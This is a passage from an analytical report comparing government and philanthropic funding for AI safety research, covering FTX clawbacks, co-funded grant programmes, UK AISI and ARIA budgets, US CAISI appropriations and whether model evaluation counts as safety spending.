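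Some recipients later returned money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had spent little of its grant and had other donors willing to fill the gap. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that ARC first set the money aside and had returned it to the bankruptcy estate by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC thought the moral question of whether to return the money was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

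The estate asked other recipients to return payments voluntarily and said it would sue those who did not. A commenter on *Process for Returning FTX Funds Announced* pointed out that interest would start only when a lawsuit did, so recipients lost little by taking time to decide. The two-year limit for US lawsuits expired in November 2024, according to Molly's post *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*. A commenter on that post then gave all of a small FTX grant to charities recommended by GiveWell and to another charity. If the grant was originally for AI safety, a tally for 2022 would still include it, even though the money went elsewhere.

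The four funds' total for 2022 is $117 million with McAleese's figure for FTX, about $104 million with the lower figure, and $85 million without FTX. Without FTX, philanthropic funding fell only slightly, to $80 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $27 million less that year, but SFF gave $23 million more. FTX therefore explains most of the apparent fall in 2023, but it barely affects the comparison with governments, because McAleese found only about $1 million of university funding for 2022.

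### Who says governments overtook philanthropy

McAleese ranked individual funders and did not compare philanthropy with government. Open Philanthropy could have been the largest single funder even if several governments together spent more. Anyone who cites his post to show that philanthropy outspent governments is inferring this from his figures, though the inference is easy for 2022.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) compares government and philanthropic funding. It says that "Government money quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023" and that philanthropy had funded the field alone until then. These claims are based on a dataset of 79 grants and budgets through mid-2026, worth $763.6 million in total. Philanthropic funders account for about $415 million, governments for $339 million, and a fund set up by AI companies for the remaining $9 million.

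The public share over the whole period is therefore 45%. Using Open Philanthropy's yearly totals ($304.5 million) instead of the grants the dataset lists individually ($176.8 million) lowers it to 38%. Governments had not overtaken philanthropy in cumulative funding on either count, so the claim can only be true of yearly amounts.

For 2023, the claim depends on how the British £100 million is counted. If all of it counts toward that year, adding McAleese's $11 million for universities and the NSF brings public funding to $136 million, compared with $80 million from the philanthropic funds. However, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also puts the budget of the UK institute that grew out of the taskforce at about £50 million a year. A full year at that rate would bring public funding to about $74 million, slightly less than philanthropy provided, and the government only announced the taskforce in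 April. Several other government budgets in the dataset also cover more than one year, including five years for Canada and four for Australia.

The author warns that some government entries are programme budgets rather than money paid out, but does not repeat this warning in the headline claim. Under the narrow definition, governments probably promised more money than philanthropists in 2023 but spent less.

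### How strong the case is before 2023

The best evidence that philanthropy was ahead in 2022 is that the philanthropic funds, excluding FTX, gave $85 million that year, while McAleese's highest estimate for universities was $64 million a year. Some of that $64 million would also have come from private sources. To reverse the order, a critic would have to find more than $20 million of additional government spending on the same kind of work.

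The case is weaker for some earlier years. McAleese counted grants in the year they were awarded, which gives a philanthropic total of only $4.3 million for 2018 and $19.6 million for 2020. A few large research council grants could have exceeded the 2018 figure. Spreading Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants over their terms would mostly fix this, because organisations such as OpenAI and CSET were still receiving money from earlier awards. The claim "until about 2023" is therefore easier to defend for money spent than for money awarded, provided the definition stays narrow and the OpenAI and CSET grants count.

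McAleese's search for public money was also limited, covering research funding in only two countries and no defence research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* does include GARD, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to protect AI systems from deliberate attempts to fool them, but it records only $10 million for the 2024 financial year and omits any earlier spending. A dataset with gaps like this cannot show that philanthropy was paying for everything before 2023.

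Readers of McAleese's post also questioned where he had drawn the boundary of the field. One asked how much AI ethics research might help reduce existential risk, since work on autonomous weapons or political deepfakes, for example, could make conflict between great powers less likely. McAleese replied that research on near-term problems was highly valuable but probably less neglected, because those problems were more visible. On academic research, he said he had concentrated on funds connected to effective altruism because he was more confident that their work was important and neglected.

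These are sensible reasons for a donor deciding where to give, but they bias a comparison between sectors. Government funding makes a subject less neglected, so a tally that concentrates on neglected work will tend to leave out the research that governments fund most heavily.

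## Programmes paid for by governments and foundations together

The $10 million a year that McAleese listed as US government funding went to a programme that Open Philanthropy partly paid for. Each dollar of such money can be credited either to the budget it came from or to the administrator, the body that runs the competition and signs the grants. The public share depends only on who paid, but announcements often credit the administrator with the whole sum.

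### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the NSF, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars and medical software. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of the 2023 and 2024 financial years. US universities and nonprofits could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also tested their methods on a working system.

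The call does not divide the $20 million between the partners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would regrant the money to researchers. This grant is probably part of the $20 million, because the NSF's model acknowledgement for recipients credits Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures with giving the agency some of the money behind their work. Good Ventures pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the two names probably refer to one contribution. Records of individual awards are no more precise. For example, a record copied on GrantEngine, for research on small self-driving cars, credits a partnership between the NSF and Open Philanthropy without giving amounts.

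The NSF chose the projects. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the proposals and anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. One could therefore reasonably credit the whole programme to the government when asking who steers AI safety research, but not when asking who pays for it.

In the first round NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned, and announced the full amount as its own investment. Many of the projects concern robots, vehicles or other physical systems. For example, a team at the University of Virginia was funded to generate rare road scenarios to find failures in self-driving software. The projects closest to alignment research are one at Harvard on generative AI and one led from UCLA on checking what AI programs generate.

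Someone using the narrow definition might count only those two projects, which would cost about $2 million if they were average in size. They would then have to reduce Open Philanthropy's contribution in the same proportion, which is easy to forget because Open Philanthropy classed its whole $5 million as work on risks from advanced AI.

If every project counts and Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the $20 million, the public share of the programme is 75%. Crediting the full amount to the NSF as administrator raises the share to 100%. Carelessly adding the $20 million in the NSF's announcement to the $5 million in Open Philanthropy's grants database would count the $5 million twice, giving a total of $25 million and a public share of 80%.

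More generally, let p be the fraction that foundations pay of a programme run by a government. The public share is

- 1 − p when the payer gets the credit
- 1 when the administrator gets the credit
- 1 / (1 + p) when the tally counts the foundations' money twice.

Double counting always overstates the public share of such a programme, but by less than crediting the administrator does. The result also depends on whether Open Philanthropy paid more than $5 million. If it paid half of the $20 million, the correct public share would be 50%.

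McAleese may have counted Open Philanthropy's $5 million twice, once in the foundation's totals and once in the NSF's $10 million a year. The effect on his totals is small. If the money was split evenly between the two rounds, moving $2.5 million from government to philanthropy would lower the public share in his 2024 table from 10% to about 8%.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. The partners included other public bodies, foundations and companies. Almost all of the project's work fits the narrow definition. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at more than £15 million, with individual grants of up to £1 million. Government of Canada (2025) gave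 a more exact total of £15.9 million, or C$29 million.

In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million, which brought the fund to £27 million, and the first 60 grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. The other £6.4 million came from Microsoft and other backers, without a published breakdown. The announcements give amounts for only three partners:

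| Partner | Published contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Canadian government | C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | up to £5 million in computing credits |
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Australia's AI Safety Institute | no amount |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | no amount |
| Foundations, nonprofits and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures | no amount |

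Even the partners' own announcements sometimes omit how much each partner contributes. Schmidt Sciences (2025), a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, described a coalition that would direct up to $20 million to research, but did not state its own share. AISI's contribution is the most important missing figure, because nobody outside the coalition can calculate the public share without it.

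#### Cash and computing

It is also unclear how much of the fund is cash. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, described the AWS credits as additional to the fund's grants. That would make the original package worth about £20 million, with credits making up as much as a quarter. But AISI's guidance for applicants describes a "£15 million global fund" whose support packages can mix cash with credits. If the £15 million included the credits, they could have made up a third of it.

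The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) mentions a substantial computing budget with AWS "and other providers", and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as one of them. Neither gives a value for the other providers' computing, and AISI has not published a split for the enlarged fund. The £5 million from AWS is an upper limit, since recipients may not use all of the credits and providing them probably costs AWS less than their face value. The credits are company money, so they are neither public nor philanthropic funding, but anyone who attributes the whole fund to the UK government may include them.

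For-profit applicants could receive venture capital in exchange for an equity stake, which also falls outside the comparison.

#### Who chose the projects

The NSF ran its programme alone, but the Alignment Project has no single administrator. AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Its researchers helped the shortlisted teams improve their proposals, which outside reviewers and a board then assessed. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AI Security Institute) allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. AISI funded some projects directly, while other recipients could sign agreements with other funders. OpenAI's money funded more of the projects that had already passed review, without changing the selection process.

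Crediting the administrator can lower the public share as well as raise it, as Canada's contribution shows. The Canadian AI Safety Institute provided its C$1 million through CIFAR, a registered charity. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, then announced four projects that would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The money appears to be the same C$1 million. The projects belong to a CIFAR research programme that the Canadian government funds (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

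Canada's contribution is entirely public if it is credited to the payer, but looks entirely philanthropic if it is credited to CIFAR, a charity that also raises money from foundations and individuals. A tally that included both announcements would count the contribution twice, recording C$2 million, half of it public. Adding either announcement to the £27 million fund would also double-count the money, because the fund already includes it.

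OpenAI's £5.6 million is company funding, because OpenAI paid it. Someone who classified the money by its administrators could instead record it as philanthropic, because Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer the grant, or as public, because AISI leads the fund that receives it.

#### The public share

A hypothetical split of the £27 million shows how much these choices matter. In this example, the total includes the full £5 million of AWS credits, foundations pay £4 million, and governments pay the £12.4 million that remains after OpenAI's grant is also subtracted. The table compares this example with the NSF programme and Canada's contribution.

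| | Credited to payer | Credited to administrator | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Canada's C$1 million | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Alignment Project (invented division) | 76% | 100% | 87% |

The administrator column assumes that AISI administers the whole fund. The last column adds the foundations' £4 million to a government total of £27 million. Recording OpenAI's grant as philanthropy would instead lower the public share from 76% to 56%.

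Transformer compared the original £15 million (about $20 million) with the roughly $12 million that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The comparison gives a good sense of the fund's size. It does not show that the British government was outspending Open Philanthropy in this area, because other partners paid part of the $20 million and the projects could run for up to two years.

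Counting by announcement date would put £15 million in 2025 and £12 million in 2026, but AISI announced the first awards in February 2026 and planned to pay recipients monthly in arrears, so researchers probably received very little in 2025. The £27 million is not an annual budget. AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

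### University salaries

Public and private money can also mix without a formal partnership. TDAI (2025), a research institute at Ohio State University, reported that Huan Sun, an associate professor there, had won two Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety research. If Ohio State, a public university, pays for some of Sun's time on these projects, taxpayers support the research too, but a list of grants shows only Open Philanthropy's money.

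The missing amount is the cost of employing the professor, multiplied by the share of their working time that they spend on the project without charging the grant, and by the share of the university's income that comes from government. Suppose a professor costs $200,000 a year to employ and spends 30% of their time on a project without charging the grant. If governments provide 40% of the university's income, they contribute $24,000 a year to the project. If the project also receives a private grant of $300,000 a year, counting the government contribution raises the public share from zero to about 7%.

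Philanthropic money can go uncounted in the same way. Harvard professors' salaries come partly from past donations, so donors may be subsidising the Harvard project that the NSF funded. The NSF did not allow applicants to promise voluntary contributions from their own institutions. This rule keeps such subsidies out of project budgets, but professors can still work hours that the grant does not pay for. The Alignment Project covers the full eligible cost of a project, including the payroll of staff who work directly on it, so its grants should leave less of the cost hidden in university budgets.

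### Tax relief

When donors give to charity, governments often give up some tax. In the United States, many donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. In the United Kingdom, a charity can usually claim 25p from the government for every £1 that a taxpayer gives under the Gift Aid scheme. If r is the average tax relief per dollar of philanthropic funding, moving the relief from donors to governments changes the public share to

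(G + rP) / (G + P)

This adjustment could be far larger than any error about the NSF programme. Excluding company money, McAleese's 2024 table has about $10 million from government and $88 million from philanthropy. The public share would rise from 10% to 19% if r were 10%, and to 42% if r were 35%.

The true value of r is hard to determine. US law limits deductions in proportion to a donor's income, so someone who gives away most of a fortune may get much less relief per dollar than someone who makes a modest gift. Donors who give shares that have risen in value may also avoid capital gains tax. Donors usually get the relief when they give to a foundation, which may be years before the foundation makes a grant for AI safety.

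There is a good case for reporting tax relief separately from public funding. Tax relief costs the treasury money, as a grant would, but the donor chooses the cause, and the government would usually give the same relief for a gift to an unrelated charity. A comparison of what governments and donors each decide to spend on AI safety should leave out the relief, while an estimate of what AI safety costs taxpayers should include it.

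None of the tallies, from Farquhar's to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, adjusts separately for tax relief or for publicly paid professors working on private grants. McAleese's allowance for universities comes closest, but it does not separate salaries from grants.

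## The UK institute and the question of evaluation budgets

AISI leads the Alignment Project and also tests AI companies' models itself. It grew out of a UK taskforce with £100 million in funding. Whether governments overtook philanthropy in 2023 depends largely on that money, so the public share depends heavily on how much the UK has actually spent on AISI and on whether testing counts as safety work.

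### From the taskforce to the institute

The UK government at first presented the £100 million as more than safety funding. In its April 2023 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it said the Foundation Model Taskforce would accelerate the country's capability in foundation models. New Electronics reported in *UK government announces £100m investment in AI foundation models* that the money would go into infrastructure for these models and procurement for public services, where the first pilots were expected within six months.

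The emphasis soon changed when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that the taskforce would lead AI safety research with the same £100 million. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Viscount Camrose repeated the figure when answering for the government in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). In November the government replaced it with the AI Safety Institute. The institute's description of itself, as copied by the grants database GrantForward, also lists £100 million in initial funding. Adding up these four announcements would give £400 million, though they all refer to the same £100 million.

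If the taskforce spent some of the money on public service pilots before the change of direction, that part was not safety funding. The two-day AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted in November 2023, raises a similar problem. It cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The response does not specify whether this came out of the £100 million. If it did, the summit accounted for more than a quarter of the taskforce's money.

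DSIT's later figures omit spending from AISI's first two years. In a memorandum to Parliament that February, DSIT (2026) recorded no research and development (R&D) spending by AISI in 2024–25, on the grounds that AISI began at the start of 2025–26. AISI must have begun earlier, because it already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. DSIT most likely gave AISI its own budget line in 2025 and had previously paid for it under another heading. A tally based on the memorandum would therefore show no UK spending on AISI in 2024–25, even though AISI was testing models that year.

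The figures are clearer from 2025–26 onwards:

| Financial year | Published figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | £100 million | Start-up funding, with no division by year |
| 2025–26 | £66 million, later £69 million | Budget, revised in February 2026 |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Budget |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Plan |

The plan comes from DSIT (2025), which set out R&D allocations to 2029–30. According to a footnote, AISI's allocation is for maintaining current operations. The £60 million a year is flat in cash terms, so inflation will reduce what it buys. At 2% inflation a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. In its budget memorandum of May 2026, DSIT (2026) confirmed the £60 million for 2026–27, a cut of £9 million or 13% from the year before.

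All of these figures are budgets, not records of what AISI spent. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and might not match final spending. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which appears in the same tables, had an R&D budget of £183.7 million for 2025–26, but its total expenditure in the annual report from DSIT (2026) was £152 million, about 17% less. The report's spending chart lists ARIA but not AISI, because AISI is a directorate of DSIT rather than a separate body.

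Future figures may be even harder to compare. Computer Weekly reported that AISI will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UK Research and Innovation will move to a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. AISI's budget will then probably appear in a different set of accounts.

The multi-year total can also be counted twice. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million would go to AISI, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The £240 million is the sum of the four annual allocations of £60 million. Adding it to the earlier £100 million and £69 million gives £409 million over the seven years from 2023–24 to 2029–30, or about £58 million a year. The UK's commitment has therefore been roughly level since the first announcement, although each new announcement could look like an increase.

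### What the budget pays for

The records describe AISI's staff in more detail than its spending. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024). The Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers when DSIT answered a parliamentary question about them (Parallel Parliament). techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* gives 23, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. By 2025–26 AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

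The £69 million budget works out at up to £690,000 per technical employee. Salaries alone are unlikely to cost that much. If a technical employee cost £150,000 a year (an invented figure), 100 of them would cost £15 million, or 22% of the budget. The remaining 78% would cover other staff, computing, contractors, grants and everything else.

AISI probably does not pay for some of its computing from its own budget. It tells recruits they will have priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, including the AI Research Resource. That network includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol (techUK (2024)). DSIT funds the network's expansion from a different budget. A fair estimate of AISI's funding would include the cost of the share of computing time it uses, but DSIT's budget tables do not give that share. Counting the whole £1.5 billion would greatly overstate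 AISI's funding, because many other researchers use the machines, while leaving it all out would understate what AISI costs.

AISI also pays outsiders. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists a contract worth £5 million before tax for help with AISI's research and evaluations, and Find a Tender (2024) lists another for biology evaluations. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers working on AI security. Even if AISI had paid out the whole fund and the whole £5 million contract in 2025–26, the two would have totalled £10 million, or 14% of that year's budget. This total excludes AISI's own contribution to the Alignment Project.

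The remaining division, between testing models and other research, matters most for the public share. AISI has tested more than 30 models, but DSIT's budget tables have a single line for the whole institute. The two activities would be hard to separate even with full access to the accounts, because the same researcher might build a method for detecting deception in AI models and then use it to test a new model.

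### AISI compared with Open Philanthropy

Comparing AISI with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, requires an estimate of AISI's spending in its first two years. If AISI and the taskforce spent the £100 million evenly over 2023–24 and 2024–25, they spent £50 million in each year. That is probably too high for the first year, because they had few staff.

A lower estimate multiplies the number of researchers by £690,000, the budget per technical employee in 2025–26. This gives about £10 million for 2023–24, with 14 researchers, and about £21 million for 2024–25, with 30. The method is crude, since a new organisation may have high setup costs and AISI was hiring throughout 2024. Together the two amounts total £31 million, which leaves £69 million of the £100 million unexplained. The summit might account for £27.7 million of that. The rest might have gone on pilots, computing or contracts,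 or the government might have spent it later.

The table converts pounds at $1.25, the rate *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses, and sets each financial year beside the calendar year in which it began. The Open Philanthropy figures for 2023 and the lower one for 2024 come from McAleese's count of grants. The others are Coefficient Giving's own commitments, except the 2026 figure, which is a projection from inside the organisation and covers its AI grants from Good Ventures.

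| Year | AISI | Open Philanthropy | AISI as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12–63 million | $46 million | 21–58% |
| 2024, McAleese's count | $26–63 million | $63.6 million | 29–50% |
| 2024, Coefficient Giving's figure | $26–63 million | $168 million | 13–27% |
| 2025 | $86 million | just under $352 million | 20% |
| 2026 | $75 million | about $1 billion | 7% |

AISI could have outspent Open Philanthropy in 2023 only if the high estimate is roughly right. It would have had to spend $63 million in a year when its team grew from one researcher to a couple of dozen, which seems unlikely unless much of the money went on something other than staff. Open Philanthropy has since pulled far ahead. Its commitments have multiplied, while AISI's budget for 2026–27 is lower than for the year before.

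Part of the foundation's apparent growth comes from the change of source. By Coefficient Giving's own figures alone, commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and the 2026 projection may include some AI grants that have little to do with safety. Neither problem is large enough to put AISI back in front. Using an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, would raise AISI's 2025 share only from 20% to 21%.

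Counting the whole Spending Review settlement in the year it was announced has a much bigger effect. At $1.25 to the pound, £240 million is $300 million. Compared with Open Philanthropy's commitments for 2025, that gives AISI 46% of the total. The foundation's figure also includes multi-year grants, so the comparison is not unfair in principle, but counting this way would leave AISI with no recorded funding in the next four years.

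### Whether testing a model counts as safety work

The case for counting evaluation as safety spending is that a danger has to be found before anyone can protect against it. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It argued that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not check the results. It also argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because the tests require secret knowledge. For example, testing whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon requires knowing how the weapon works.

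An evaluation can reduce harm only if AISI gets access to the model, preferably before release, and its tests reveal a real danger. The developer then has to improve the safeguards or delay the release, or the government has to respond in some other way. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and that this helped to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A sceptic would want to know what changed as a result.

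The case against counting evaluation as safety funding begins with the fact that testing a model does not make it less dangerous. AISI cannot force anyone to act on its findings. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system "safe". DSIT also acknowledged that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" and might have fundamental limits. Evaluators can underestimate a model's capabilities, and a reassuring result might encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

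Both sides can accept these facts and still disagree about whether spending should be classified by its purpose or by its direct effect. The narrow definition uses purpose, and testing whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself is clearly meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Tallies also include alignment research that fails to make any model safer. The argument for counting evaluation therefore seems stronger under the narrow definition.

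Leaving evaluation out makes more sense if the question is instead who pays to develop methods that make AI safer. A donor might ask this because evaluation already has a willing government funder and research on new training methods does not. The 2024 post that sorted Open Philanthropy's grants can be used to compare the two kinds of spending in philanthropy.

Not everything AISI planned to test would pass the narrow definition in any case. The founding paper listed four priorities:

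- capabilities that could help criminals or other attackers, for example in cybercrime or biology
- effects on society, such as bias, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- the strength of models' safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to people losing control of AI.

Work on bias and privacy belongs mainly to the broad definition, as would tests concerned with ordinary crime. Those tests may have become more important in February 2025, when the government renamed the institute and issued a statement emphasising national security and protecting citizens from crime (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

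AISI also does more than test. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that AISI researches the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). Even a safety funding estimate that excludes all evaluation should therefore include part of AISI's budget.

### The public share with and without evaluation

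Whichever rule a tally uses, it has to apply the same one to philanthropy. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do, including the length of the software tasks they can complete. If a tally leaves out AISI's spending on testing, it should also leave out donations for METR's testing. The same goes for donations for testing by Apollo Research, an evaluation group that AISI partnered with.

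Suppose evaluation makes up a fraction g of public funding and a fraction f of philanthropic funding. Leaving it out changes the public share to

G(1 − g) / (G(1 − g) + P(1 − f))

Leaving out evaluation lowers the public share if evaluation takes up a larger fraction of the government's budget than of the foundations' grants. If the two fractions are equal, the share stays the same. The fraction is probably larger for AISI than for Open Philanthropy, because testing is one of AISI's main functions, while Open Philanthropy also funds alignment research, training, policy work and much else.

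The size of the effect depends on the share of each funder's spending that goes to evaluation, which the published totals don't include. The next table assumes, purely as an example, that evaluation takes half of AISI's budget and a tenth of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. It uses the high estimates for AISI in 2023 and 2024 and compares only these two funders.

| Year | Evaluation counted | Evaluation left out |
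|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58% | 43% |
| 2024, McAleese's count | 50% | 35% |
| 2024, Coefficient Giving's figure | 27% | 17% |
| 2025 | 20% | 12% |
| 2026 | 7% | 4% |

If the UK spent close to £50 million in the taskforce's first year, then whether it or Open Philanthropy was the larger funder in 2023 depends on whether evaluation counts as safety funding. Under the low estimate for 2023, Open Philanthropy is ahead either way, and the public share is 21% if evaluation counts and 13% if it doesn't. By 2025, Open Philanthropy is well ahead under both rules.

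Classifying AISI as a testing body and excluding its whole budget would go too far, because it would also remove AISI's grants for alignment research. AISI's share would then be zero in every year. A rule that excludes AISI's testing but keeps philanthropic grants for evaluation is inconsistent, but it distorts the share less. With the same assumptions, it would put AISI's share for 2025 at 11% instead of 12%. The error would be larger in a tally of all donors if a bigger part of their money went to groups such as METR.

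In 2025, half of Open Philanthropy's grants, or about $176 million, would have had to pay for evaluation for the choice of rule to make no difference. Reaching that figure would probably require defining evaluation very broadly. Even counting Epoch AI's latest grant, on the grounds that studying trends in AI capabilities is a kind of evaluation, would add only about $23 million a year.

### Safeguarded AI

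This argument mostly doesn't apply to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, because the programme pays researchers to develop safety methods directly. It originally aimed to use advanced AI to build systems with verifiable safety guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that a system meets a precise specification. Unlike a test, which can only show that a system behaved well in the cases tried, a proof covers every case the specification describes. But the proof is only as useful as the specification, which people have to get right.

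The programme's Technical Area 1 (TA1) was to produce the mathematical tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, and Technical Area 2 (TA2) was to develop machine learning systems that could use those tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered an £18 million grant to one organisation to run all of the TA2 research, with applications due on 1 October 2025. In an earlier phase, ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

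ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon be able to do much of what TA2 was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team had become less valuable. He had already concluded that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, and the agency's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the selection immediately.

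Dalrymple partly based this judgement on METR's measurements, which had also shown several models in a row exceeding expectations. This supports the case for counting evaluation as safety funding. METR's results helped a public agency avoid spending £18 million on research that companies seemed likely to do anyway, even though measuring the models did not make them safer. But Dalrymple had seen the same trend himself, so he might have made the same decision without METR.

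ARIA instead expanded TA1, whose tools were originally for checking AI that controls physical systems. They would now also verify software and computer hardware, and audit groups of AI systems working together. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with mathematically proven security, which could protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attack. Dalrymple has since left the director's post, and Ammann writes as his successor in the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

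These changes make the programme harder to classify. The original plan fits the narrow definition well, but a secure firewall would protect people from ordinary hackers as well as AI-assisted attacks, and governments have funded computer security for decades without calling it AI safety. Dalrymple argues for including it because AI lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. He also expected AI companies to use the open-source tools to train their models in formal reasoning. Direct research, like evaluation, can therefore make AI more capable as well as safer.

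Counting announcements can also overstate public funding, as the cancelled grant shows. At $1.25 to the pound, its £18 million is $22.5 million. Adding that to AISI's funding for 2025 would raise the public share, excluding evaluation, from 12% to 17%, although no researcher received the money. The £18 million should count in later years if ARIA spends it on TA1 instead, and not at all if ARIA moves it to a programme on another subject.

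ARIA's overall budget gives only a loose upper limit on what Safeguarded AI has cost. DSIT plans to give the agency £1.22 billion between 2026–27 and 2029–30, but most of its work has nothing to do with AI safety. The limit is tighter for 2024–25, when DSIT's memorandum implies that ARIA spent £31 million on R&D across all its programmes. Safeguarded AI must have received less than that in that year, regardless of how much ARIA had announced for it.

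## Safety institutes in the United States and other countries

The United States launched an AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023 as the United Kingdom, according to veda.ng, a personal website. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The British institute inherited a taskforce with £100 million, but the American one had no appropriation of its own until 2024, so it cannot have helped governments overtake philanthropy in 2023. The American institute had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year.

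### The US institute's budget

The US president requests funding for a federal agency, and Congress appropriates an amount, which gives the agency legal permission to use the money. The agency then obligates the money by hiring staff, signing contracts and awarding grants, and pays it out afterwards. Congress can also authorise funding in a separate law, which sets a level for later appropriations but provides no money.

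For the 2024 financial year, which began in October 2023, Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to establish the institute (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*). The $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have spent less.

President Biden asked for much more for fiscal year 2025, but sources give at least three figures for the request. *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed $50 million for the institute. The White House described $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department, including the institute. Public Knowledge (2025), another advocacy group, says NIST wanted an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. These figures largely describe the same money, so adding them would inflate a request of about $50 million to $163 million.

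Congress did not provide the increase. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had told a hearing in May 2024 that it would be "very, very tough" to continue without more money for the institute (Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024)). In March 2025 Congress extended the 2024 funding arrangements through September, and NIST reported that funding for its main research account was unchanged from the year before, apart from projects requested by individual members of Congress. If the ceiling also carried over, the institute could again use up to $10 million.

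The institute also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan was mainly for testing models and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than that of the institute's own funding. IFP, a think tank, spreads the loan over 2025 and 2026. If NIST repays the loan from a later appropriation, a tally that includes both the loan and that appropriation will count the same money twice.

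In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign AI. The administration was trying to shrink NIST at the time. NIST (2025) requested $707 million for its main research account in 2026, down from $1.08 billion in 2024, although more than half of the cut came from removing the projects requested by members of Congress.

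Congress rejected the cut and kept CAISI's ceiling unchanged. It told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, with up to $10 million of that going through CAISI (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*). A later letter from House members, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI and left out "up to", which makes the maximum look like a budget.

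In the table below, a dash marks a missing figure, not zero.

| Financial year | Requested for the institute | Appropriated | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | up to $10 million | – |
| 2025 | $50 million | up to $10 million, if the 2024 ceiling carried over | $5 million |
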